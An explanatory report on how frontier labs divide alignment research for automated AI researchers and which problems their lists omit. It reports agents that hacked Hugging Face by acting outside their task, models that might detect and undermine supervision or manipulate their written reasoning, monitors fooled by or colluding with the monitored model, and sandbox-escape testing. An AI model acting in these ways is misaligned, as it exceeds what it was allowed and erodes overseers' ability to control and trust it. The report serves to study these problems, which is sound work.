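# How frontier labs divide alignment research for automated researchers, and which problems the division leaves out

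## What are automated alignment plans, and why does their division of the work matter?

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems behave as their builders intend. The work is hardest where people cannot judge for themselves whether a system has done well. TIME gave the example of a chief executive who asks a chatbot how to maximize her company's profits. She could probably tell if GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest released model at the time, gave advice that would bankrupt the firm, but a far more capable system might give advice too complex for her to assess.

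An automated alignment plan is a proposal to hand a growing share of alignment research to AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used the name automated alignment researcher (AAR) for an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches a generic version of the plan that draws on several earlier proposals. A developer begins with an agent that is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden objective. Copies of the agent work with human researchers to align the next, somewhat more capable model. This work ends in an overall safety assessment, which is a judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely the next model is to be dangerous. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the new model,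 which then helps to align its own successor.

In this sketch, people delegate more with each round. Early on, they set the targets and research directions and put the safety assessment together. Later, the agents invent new methods and ways to measure them, and people act much like a funding body, judging finished research and deciding where resources go.

### Why hand the work to agents

AI already speeds up the building of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May. If alignment research continues at human speed, it will fall behind. Anthropic gives this worry as a motive in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes its first experiment with agents that do alignment research.

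Human researchers are also scarce. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, argues in *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that the problem may need a lot of labour fast, and that humans are slow and few. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, was optimistic in a 2023 podcast interview, Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He said that more people work on making AI capable than on aligning it, so if automation helps both groups equally, the smaller one gains more. That is true if agents add the same amount of labour to each group, because the alignment group then grows proportionally more. But if agents multiply each group's output by the same factor, the ratio between them doesn't change. The help may also be unequal. A member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*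 that alignment may have few tasks where an agent can safely try something and learn from the outcome.

Leike expected AI systems to take over one type of task after another from everyone on the team. He wanted 99% or 99.9% of the tasks automated because the tasks that only people can do limit the team's output. If agents take over a share *a* of the work and this takes negligible human time, the same staff can finish 1/(1 − *a*) times as much. Automating 90% of the tasks gives ten times the output, 99% gives a hundred times, and 99.9% gives a thousand times.

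### The areas that agents start from

Each lab has a research portfolio, which is the research areas it names or funds and the effort each one gets. Human researchers drew up those areas, and automated researchers start from them. This starting split is the inherited division.

The inherited division works as a kind of scaffolding, but AI papers mostly use that word for the harness, which is the software, tools and instructions around an agent. In Anthropic's experiment, the harness gave each of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to work, a forum for sharing findings, storage for code and access to a server that scored its ideas. People had set the division before the experiment ran, by deciding that the problem worth researching was how a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

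Four areas form the usual starting point, and OpenAI's Superalignment program put them together as a set in 2023.

Scalable oversight covers ways to supervise AI on tasks that humans cannot judge well unaided, mostly by having other AI systems help. Similarly, a car owner who cannot tell whether a repair quote is honest can ask a second mechanic to mark the doubtful line, then check only that line. The approach rests on the idea that evaluating something is easier than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) illustrated this with smartphones, which are much easier to choose than to build. He acknowledged exceptions such as cryptography, but claimed that the rule holds for academic research, including alignment research.

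Generalization is how a model behaves on tasks unlike those it was supervised on. Researchers hope that training on tasks people can check will carry over to tasks they can't check. In the most extreme version, a developer collects ordinary human feedback and hopes that the model has picked up human values from it. Leike (2024) admitted in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that he had doubted this version.

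Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, as opposed to its outputs. It is similar to a doctor ordering a scan instead of relying on what the patient reports.

OpenAI's 2023 plan included adversarial testing, which meant deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its alignment methods could detect them. Leike later described a similar approach, in which researchers train models to subvert oversight or to plant flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible.

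### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A research area has to be broken into tasks before an agent can work on it, and much depends on whether anyone can check the results. In 2024, Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, and Bowkis and colleagues build on this distinction. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, so success can be verified and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

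Weak-to-strong supervision, the problem in Anthropic's experiment, shows how researchers make a vague question crisp. To mimic humans supervising AI smarter than themselves, they train a strong model (the student) on labels from a weaker one (the teacher). They then compute the performance gap recovered (PGR), the student's improvement over its teacher divided by the improvement it would have made if trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Anthropic chose the problem because it has this one objective measure, and said that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

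Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can easily judge whether a picture shows a bus, though nobody can write down the exact criteria. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, and they think alignment has many. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run a benchmark and adjust, which Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" work in his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* The equivalent in alignment would be to deploy a possibly dangerous model and watch whether it does harm. Nobody can do that safely, so researchers study substitutes such as honesty tests and weaker models, and then have to judge how well the results apply to the model they care about.

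The distinction also affects how far to trust reports of what agents can do. The post *benchmarking real work* argues that benchmarks overestimate capability because they oversample tasks on which a model can improve its score step by step, which are also the tasks that suit its training. It adds, anecdotally, that models seem to do worse when people grade the work by hand.

In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Steering includes judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough. This is the most important item for the division of work that automated researchers inherit, because drawing up a list of alignment areas requires the same judgement. The people who drew up the list may have judged well, but they have no score to confirm it, and an agent that works hard inside one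 area gets no signal about whether the list was complete.

### From a 2022 proposal to research agents

Leike proposed the idea on 29 March 2022 in "A minimal viable product for alignment", a post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem* with a subtitle about bootstrapping a solution. That August, his employer, OpenAI, published *Our approach to alignment research*, which included training AI systems to do alignment research, along with learning from human feedback and using AI to help human evaluators.

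In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Leike and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. They aimed to solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI within four years by building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, where his team kept working on how to align an automated researcher.

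Anthropic published the weak-to-strong experiment in April 2026, reporting that the agents far outscored a baseline set by two of its researchers. In an August study, Anthropic had Claude train other models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy, and reported progress on all ten. People chose the problems and the metrics in both studies.

In early September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition without doing any alignment work. The intern works under human direction, and OpenAI says people still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported in the same month that a human had needed to step in on more than half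 of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

### How much research agents do now

Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic released the 26% figure on 17 September 2026, together with other measures of the pace of AI development. The figure comes from a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). At AL3, the AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In August, Claude was at AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and at AL3 or above for more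 than 90%. It did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

The figure needs some care because Anthropic measured itself, from internal records such as Slack messages, and acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings. The word "leads" also overstates the definition of AL4, in which a person still writes the prompt. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic's employees progress from carrying out a task that someone else specified, to designing an approach to a goal, to deciding which problems are worth working on. On Epoch's scale, identifying the problem belongs to AL5, and Anthropic reports nothing at that level. By the company's own account, then, people still choose the problems in everything the index covers.

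The index covers AI research and development as a whole, and neither Mint nor Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports a separate score for alignment. The closest figure is the share of computing power that went to safety. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% where AI drove the research. This could mean that agents devote a larger share of computing power to safety than people do, though the figures cover only one week. Ghaffary describes the same 6 to 12% as going to safety monitoring, which could mean watching agents at work rather than alignment research. Neither account breaks the share down by area, such as interpretability or scalable oversight, so the figures don't show how Anthropic divides its alignment research.

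### Problems that belong to no area

In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Suppose a lab puts 90% of its effort into areas where agents can work and 10% into an area where they can't, and agents then multiply the output in the first group by a hundred. The remaining area gets as much work as before, but its share of the total falls from 10% to about 0.1%. A problem that belongs to no area got no work before the agents and still gets none.

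Human researchers could work on the problems that agents leave out. Leike told Filan that as agents take over tasks, he would expect people to focus increasingly on the tasks that agents are not doing. That would help with known work that no agent can yet do. It is less clear that it would help with a problem missing from the list, since nobody would count it as a remaining task. People may also spend the time that agents save on reviewing, as Bowkis and colleagues expect that human reviewers may face pressure to check large volumes of agent-written research quickly. It is therefore unclear whether anyone, human or agent, would work on an alignment problem outside every area in the inherited division before a safety assessment needed the answer.

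## How did OpenAI's Superalignment program divide the work?

The usual list of alignment research areas came from a single goal, not from a survey of everything that could go wrong with AI. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced OpenAI's program, Leike and Sutskever proposed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on a vast amount of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. Every area they listed was part of the procedure for making that researcher trustworthy.

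### From one goal to five areas

The plan started from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers already used to train chatbots. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This stops working when people can't tell which answer is better. In 2022, OpenAI thought it could probably build AI that would substantially advance alignment research even "without fundamentally new alignment ideas". A year later, Leike and Sutskever called for breakthroughs and set out three steps for aligning the first automated researcher: train it, validate it and stress test the whole procedure.

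Training a model requires a signal of whether its work was good. People cannot grade much of alignment research unaided, so OpenAI planned to have AI systems help them, an approach called scalable oversight. In his 2023 interview with Filan, Leike described this as a natural continuation of RLHF and gave debate as an example. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them, which may be easier than working out the answer alone.

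Even with help, reviewers would see only a small part of the work. Leike imagined a system doing as much research as millions of people. If assisted reviewers could check 10,000 of every million outputs, the other 99% would be reliable only if the model behaved just as well when nobody checked. This is why OpenAI put generalization in the same step as scalable oversight.

A model that does well in training may still have faults, so as a second step OpenAI planned two automated searches for them. The first was for problematic behaviour. Leike and Sutskever labelled this search robustness, a fifth area beside the four in the usual list. The second, automated interpretability, was for problematic internals. Examining the internals helps because the behavioural search can only find a fault by testing a situation that triggers it, and a model that recognizes tests might behave well in all of them.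 In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever acknowledged that future models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

The last step was adversarial testing, in which the team would deliberately misalign models and check whether its searches caught them. The test was needed because a search might find nothing either because the model is fine or because the search is poor. If the searches caught only eleven of twenty models with serious planted faults, for example, finding nothing in the real model would be weak evidence that it was fine.

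### A quality-control line for one model

The procedure resembles quality control in a factory where a manager sometimes slips a defective item onto the belt to see whether the inspectors notice. Leike also wanted to measure a model's dangerous skills, such as the ability to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company, and to compare those skills with how much the model helped alignment research. All of these checks concern whether people can trust a particular model with the job.

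This implies that a problem belongs on the list if solving it helps someone build or certify that model. Thousands of copies of the researcher could each pass every test, then work together and settle into a harmful way of working that no copy would have chosen alone. A developer could try to extend the behavioural search to groups, but none of the five areas was designed for that. The list also has no area for deciding whose intentions an AI system should follow when people disagree. Leike and Sutskever asked how to make AI systems follow human intent, which assumes someone has already settled what that intent is.

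OpenAI did not claim that the team's five areas covered everything. It said it was working with interdisciplinary experts on "related sociotechnical problems", to make sure its technical solutions took account of broader human concerns. Other efforts at the company dealt with misuse, economic disruption, disinformation and bias, and the announcement mentioned the need for new institutions of governance. People were therefore working on some of the problems outside the five areas. But an automated researcher built to do the Superalignment team's work would start from the team's list, so it would not help those people unless someone gave it their problems too.

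OpenAI also expected the list to change, writing that "we'll likely add entirely new research areas". This weakens the objection that the plan ruled out other problems in advance. But it is still unclear how the team would notice a missing problem. The plan's checks are meant to find faults in models, and a model could pass all of them while an important research problem went unexamined.

None of the five areas covered how to combine evidence into an overall safety assessment, an omission that matters even if the goal is only to certify a single model. In another footnote, Leike and Sutskever wrote that they would count the problem as solved only if they also convinced other machine learning and safety researchers with evidence and arguments. The five areas would produce evidence in the form of search results, internal measurements and detection rates, but a team could make progress in all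 five and still not know whether the model was safe enough to use.

OpenAI chose these areas partly because it saw superintelligence alignment as "fundamentally a machine learning problem". It wanted to recruit machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, and the areas suit people who run experiments on models. This was a sensible way to staff a team quickly, but it may have favoured problems similar to those the experts already knew.

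### What Leike expected the researcher to do

Leike told Filan that alignment work consists of two kinds of tasks. Some, like implementing and running experiments, look like ordinary machine learning, and he expected the field as a whole to automate them. The others are about deciding what to do, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight or what to work on after finishing a paper. He wanted his team to focus on automating these decisions. Alignment was still vague and confusing, he said, and experts disagreed about which directions were most promising, so help with choosing what to do would be especially valuable.

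The plan was therefore more ambitious than giving agents a list of experiments to run. But Leike's examples of high-level questions were how to improve scalable oversight and how to make progress in interpretability, and an agent could answer both well without asking whether those were the right areas to work on.

Filan objected that a system able to do this work would have to be creative, good at planning and knowledgeable about misalignment, which sounds dangerous in itself. He asked what would be left for such a system to solve if people could already align it. Leike replied that it was an empirical question which skills would arrive first. He also thought the system would not need long-term goals, because people could give it small, self-contained tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment or suggesting next steps for a paper, and combine the results.

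Filan doubted that suggesting next steps was a small task, because a good suggestion depends on what would help to solve superintelligence alignment in four years. Leike proposed putting the broader goals in the prompt and training the system on a person's immediate judgement of its suggestion. The person would judge whether the direction looked better than any they could have thought of, instead of waiting years to see whether it worked. This makes training practical and leaves room for ideas that the person would not have had. But the person must be able to see an idea's value straight away, which is hard when nobody has worked on the problem before.

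Training a system on small pieces of work might make it less capable than training it on whole projects. Leike accepted this possible loss of capability, which researchers call an alignment tax, because an automated alignment researcher would only have to be useful to OpenAI and would not have to compete in the market as a chatbot does.

Leike expected the first automated researcher to start by aligning the next version of itself, which could then apply "even more brain power" to superintelligence alignment. He thought superintelligence would bring many other problems, partly because developers would have to align it on every kind of task and would need much more confidence than tests alone could give. He hoped that formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has some property) or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees might play a part. But he said he didn't know what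 a solution would look like, and didn't think anyone else did.

The 2023 list was therefore a starting point. Leike was relying on later AI systems, and the people who would stay involved, to work on problems his team could not yet describe. That is reasonable only if the systems can recognize such problems, which the tests on his list were not designed to measure.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

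The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came from the generalization area and introduced the PGR measure. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues published it in December 2023. They first trained the teacher on correct answers, then trained the student on the teacher's labels for new examples, including the wrong ones.

The team tried this on language-understanding datasets, chess puzzles, and predictions of which chatbot answers people prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a roughly GPT-2-level model typically recovered around half of the gap. The researchers then changed the training to reinforce the student's confident answers, even where they disagreed with the teacher's labels. This raised the figure to nearly 80% and brought the student close to the level of GPT-3.5.

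The results were much worse on the preference task, where simple training on the weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap. This is the most discouraging result for alignment, because RLHF uses models of human preferences to supply the reward.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes two ways in which its setup might be easier than the real problem. A superhuman model might be very good at imitating human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 may have been worse at imitating a weaker model's errors. GPT-4 had also trained on a great deal of human text related to the test tasks, and there may be no such text about tasks that no human can do.

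The paper still gave researchers an experiment that was inexpensive to run and produced a single score. This allowed Anthropic to give agents the same problem in 2026, almost two years after OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team.

### Did OpenAI still have a public alignment agenda?

After OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, outsiders had less information about how the company divided its alignment work. In *Announcing*, a December 2025 post launching OpenAI's alignment research blog, a member of the alignment team recalled joining in January 2025 and finding more safety research than expected. Much of it had no place to be published because it was too short or informal for the company's main blog.

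In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi reviewed OpenAI's general statement of its approach. He argued that even a full solution to alignment would leave competitors under pressure to give AI systems more and more authority. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that Altman hosted a livestream in late October 2025 about the plan for an automated researcher. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a safety model there with five layers: value alignment, goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness and systemic safety.

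In the blog's first post, *Hello World*, OpenAI described alignment as the shared work of many teams but did not list research areas. The company said it wanted AI systems to follow human intent, avoid catastrophic behaviour and remain controllable.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had published aims and a set of layers, and it was backing a particular research method, chain-of-thought monitoring, so it is too strong to say that it had no public alignment agenda. But the layers describe qualities that a safe system should have, and an outsider could not tell from them which problems OpenAI's researchers were working on or why. Neither the layers nor the blog's opening post provided an agenda in the 2023 sense of a list of problems with reasons for choosing them.

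### What OpenAI kept, dropped and added

The closest thing to a successor is Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), which separates goal alignment from value alignment in order to organize research. Goal alignment is whether an AI system tries to accomplish the goal people set for it. Value alignment is whether it holds to a set of principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or its situation is unfamiliar. Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long term and generalization the fundamental challenge, since capable models keep encountering situations unlike those in training.

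Pachocki described two main ways of training for alignment, and neither solves this problem. In the first, AI graders reward behaviour that fits a written set of principles. This works well in the average case but depends heavily on which situations the training covered. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki noted that they had followed a rule against manipulating people but had taken other actions outside their task. The second way draws on examples of good behaviour in the text a model first learned from. But later training on very hard objectives can teach the model to adjust its good-sounding reasoning to fit the goal.

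OpenAI's main bet for checking the results is chain-of-thought monitoring, which was not one of the 2023 areas. It means reading the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they act. If training grades the outcome but not the steps, the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of them. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid these steps from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make the steps look good.

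Monitoring models' written reasoning serves some of the purposes that the 2023 plan assigned to behavioural searches and interpretability, but Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers often have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing their reasoning out. He hopes to combine this method with monitors that read a model's internal activity.

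In its 2026 statements, OpenAI also gave much more attention to what happens if alignment fails. It grouped its safeguards into monitoring, alignment and containment in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). Containment means restricting what a model can reach, for example by running it in an isolated environment called a sandbox. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described four layers of protection and said that it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment.

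| Area | Place in OpenAI's 2026 statements |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Continues in practice as AI graders; Pachocki does not use the term |
| Generalization | The central problem, for which Pachocki sees no satisfactory theory |
| Robustness | Continues through behavioural tests |
| Automated interpretability | A possible aid to chain-of-thought monitoring |
| Adversarial testing | Continues, with attacks on sandboxes as a new focus |
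| Chain-of-thought monitoring | New, and the main bet for checking alignment |
| Containment | New |
| Safety cases | New |

Adversarial testing changed the most among the original areas. In 2023, OpenAI wanted to deliberately make models misaligned and see whether its methods could detect it. In 2026, it described having its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes. That tests containment, so it cannot show whether researchers would recognize a misaligned model that behaves well. Pachocki's essay does not mention deliberately misaligning models, although researchers at OpenAI may still be doing it.

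Safety cases address the omission in the 2023 list because they combine the evidence. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI described them as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk and called for such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI recommended having several senior managers review each case and letting any one of them veto the run.

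These guidelines are still a form of quality control, and in one respect they are narrower than the 2023 plan. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that they cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, even inside the company. They do extend beyond a single model in one way, because OpenAI wants to trace where a misaligned model's outputs have gone, such as into another model's training.

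Checking one model at a time may not be enough. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company tightened security around its Astra model in August after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI thinks researchers probably moved some of their work to models with fewer restrictions. That may have been safe, but checking only Astra could not establish whether it was.

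Some of the additions came in response to failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then built new evaluations, worked on alignment over long tasks and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. These additions fit the 2023 prediction that the list would grow.

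### A broader researcher

The largest change is that Leike's team wanted an automated alignment researcher, while OpenAI now wants an automated AI researcher that advances both deep learning and alignment. OpenAI points out that such a system could also be an alignment researcher. The new goal weakens Leike's argument about the alignment tax. He could accept a less capable system because it only had to help with alignment, but a company that also uses the system to build its next product has a reason to want the more capable version.

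The agents also have to divide their time between alignment and other work. Pachocki wants the increasingly automated research process to focus on new alignment and monitoring methods and on safety cases for more capable systems. He also calls for preventing extreme concentrations of power and keeping people involved in AI's self-improvement. He names finding ways to keep people involved as one of OpenAI's priorities, but he does not break it down into research problems as he does for alignment training and monitoring.

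People at OpenAI still choose what the agents work on. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which begins with deciding what to work on. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the text that agents produced. Planning takes fewer words than writing code, so this measure may understate the agents' influence on decisions. According to Fortune (2026), the system OpenAI hopes to build by March 2028 could set its own research questions.

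## How do Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide it?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published their own lists of alignment problems. Anthropic started from its uncertainty about how hard alignment will be, and Google DeepMind started from the ways AI could do severe harm, whereas OpenAI derived its list from the goal of building an automated researcher. Many of their headings match OpenAI's, but an agent could end up with different work depending on which list it started from.

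### Anthropic's portfolio

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023, four months before OpenAI announced Superalignment. Anthropic thought it could not predict how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it described three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as RLHF are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large enough research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build one.

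Anthropic wanted a "portfolio approach" to research that would be useful in all three scenarios. It planned to develop better techniques for making AI systems safe and better ways to tell how safe a system is. If alignment is manageable, the techniques solve the problem and the measurements confirm it. If alignment is close to impossible, the techniques fail, and Anthropic can use the measurements as evidence to persuade others to stop. The company also warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, which is a reason to be cautious about reassuring results.

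The portfolio hedges against one uncertainty, how hard alignment is. Anthropic could prepare for every level of difficulty and still leave out a whole kind of problem.

Anthropic named six areas. Scalable oversight was much the same as OpenAI's. Mechanistic interpretability means reverse engineering a model into steps that people can follow. Anthropic called it a "big, risky bet" and pursued it because other methods seemed almost useless for telling an aligned model from one that acts aligned in every test. Process-oriented learning means rewarding a model for taking steps that people understand and approve of, instead of for the final result. Societal impacts and evaluations covered how people might use AI systems and how that would affect the economy and society.

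OpenAI used adversarial testing to check whether its detection methods worked. Anthropic's testing for dangerous failure modes was similar, but its purpose was to train traits such as deception into models too weak to be dangerous and learn how those traits arise and change as models grow.

Anthropic's "understanding generalization" was different research from the generalization work on OpenAI's list. OpenAI asked whether a model would behave well on tasks that nobody could supervise. Anthropic wanted to trace a model's outputs back to its training data to find out, for example, whether a model that role-plays deception is repeating text it has seen or has made deception part of how it behaves everywhere. An agent told to work on generalization would need to know which of these its lab meant.

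Anthropic hoped to discover missing problems through experiments. It argued that researchers who rely on theory alone could easily fixate on problems that never arise, or "miss large problems that do". Experiments on real models help with faults that today's models already have. But Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that some problems might appear only once AI systems can understand their situation or deceive people. Experiments on weaker models may give little warning of those problems.

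### A list built from staff suggestions

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) is a longer list for outside researchers who want to know what work would help AI developers. Anthropic's Alignment Science team asked its members to describe problems or directions they thought important, and sorted the answers into categories afterwards.

The six main categories include evaluating capabilities, which means finding out what AI systems can do in the real world, since models quickly reach the top of most benchmarks. Evaluating alignment covers how a model tends to behave, including whether it has goals it hides. Understanding model cognition covers what led a model to an output, and whether its written reasoning can be trusted as an account of that. Adversarial robustness covers attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering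 questions it would normally refuse.

Scalable oversight includes weak-to-strong supervision, which OpenAI had put under generalization. The team was especially interested in cases where the supervisor makes systematic errors and the model is smart enough to exploit them.

AI control, which had no heading of its own in 2023, means surrounding a model with safeguards strong enough that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. One method is to have a second AI system check everything the first one does. But the second system might fail exactly when the first misbehaves, either because the first has tricked it or because the two are cooperating.

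The list ends with a "miscellaneous" category for two promising problems that did not fit elsewhere. One is unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge a model has already learned. The other is governing large groups of AI agents. The team pointed out that a group can fail even if every agent in it is aligned. Small harms that each agent considers negligible might add up. Several agents might also notice a serious problem but all fail to act because responsibility is unclear. The team suggested restricting what agents can do in particular contexts, or rewarding cooperative behaviour, and learning these rules by observing what goes wrong.

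The governance problem is likely to matter most to a company that runs as many agents as Anthropic does. Its place under "miscellaneous" shows that it didn't fit the other categories, which mostly concern one model and whoever supervises or attacks it, but not that the team thought it unimportant. A lab that gave its agents only the six main categories would leave this problem out.

Anthropic called the list "more of a tasting menu" than a comprehensive list, and said it was not a list of what the company was working on. It included many directions that Anthropic wanted to see progress in but had no capacity to pursue.

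Collecting suggestions from staff has an advantage over OpenAI's method, because a problem doesn't have to serve a single overall goal to get onto the list. The multi-agent problem probably got there this way. But the suggestions could only include problems someone on the team already had in mind, and people on an alignment science team have similar training and interests.

### How Anthropic organizes the work now

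Anthropic currently divides its alignment team's work into two strands. The first, alignment training, covers the persona Claude should have and the methods and data for training Claude. The second, evaluation and oversight, covers testing models and building safeguards around them. Separate teams work on interpretability and societal impacts, and another, the Frontier Red Team, tests the limits of what AI systems can do. Anthropic's research page lists 51 posts for alignment, 38 for the Frontier Red Team, 35 for interpretability and 25 for societal impacts. These numbers are only a rough guide to effort, since a short note counts as much as a year-long project.

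Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an outside survey, gives a finer breakdown. It lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, including teams for control, stress-testing alignment and model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration). None of the teams' names refers to groups of agents, although one of the teams may still work on problems involving them.

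Anthropic's fellows program funds researchers to work with its staff for four months. The program's areas for 2026 include scalable oversight, control, adversarial robustness, model organisms, mechanistic interpretability, AI security and model welfare. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. Anthropic refers applicants to the 2025 recommendations for a fuller list of areas, so those recommendations have some influence on what people work on.

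Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and the fellows choose among them and help shape them. This is a human version of the inherited division, because the fellows start from problems their mentors picked. They still have more freedom than the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, all of which received the same problem.

### Google DeepMind starts from harms

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. The plan concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They thought such a system could plausibly exist by 2030.

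They divide the risks into four areas, mainly according to who is at fault. In misuse, a person tells an AI system to do harm, for example by attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something harmful that its developer did not intend, such as giving a convincing answer that it knows is wrong. Mistakes are harms the system causes without realizing it. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

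The plan covers misuse and misalignment but not mistakes or structural risks. Shah and colleagues left out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. They admit that such harm is unlikely partly because the bar for "severe" is so high. They left out structural risks because each one often needs its own solution, and the solutions often require new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone.

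The governance problem in Anthropic's miscellaneous category seems to belong here. If every agent is aligned and the group still fails, changing one system's alignment would not have prevented the failure. That fits Shah and colleagues' definition of a structural risk. They say much of their technical work will also help with structural risks, for instance because regulators can require particular alignment targets if developers can align a model to any target they choose. But that helps with a failure among many agents only if someone already knows what target would prevent it.

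Google DeepMind (2025) described its approach as "systematic and comprehensive" in the post announcing the paper, but Shah and colleagues say in the paper that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They postpone several topics, including goal drift and the new risks that superintelligence might bring. They also leave out agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and intelligence rigorously, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check how a system behaves. They consider both areas worth funding, but they wanted an "anytime" plan, meaning one that the company could put into practice quickly if AGI arrived soon.

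### Two lines of defence against misalignment

The first line of defence is to train an aligned model. Google DeepMind uses the name "amplified oversight" for much of what the other labs call "scalable oversight". Its goal is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect. One way to approach this standard is a debate in which two copies of a model criticize each other's work. Developers then use the feedback to train the model, which the plan calls "guiding model behaviour". Robust training means finding situations in which the model would still behave badly and adding them to the training.

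The second line of defence is designed on the assumption that the training has failed. Developers treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and recording what it does. A monitor that uses little compute screens all of the model's outputs and passes the most suspicious ones to a more capable monitor that uses more. Research on interpretability, on getting models to estimate their own uncertainty and on safer designs would strengthen both lines.

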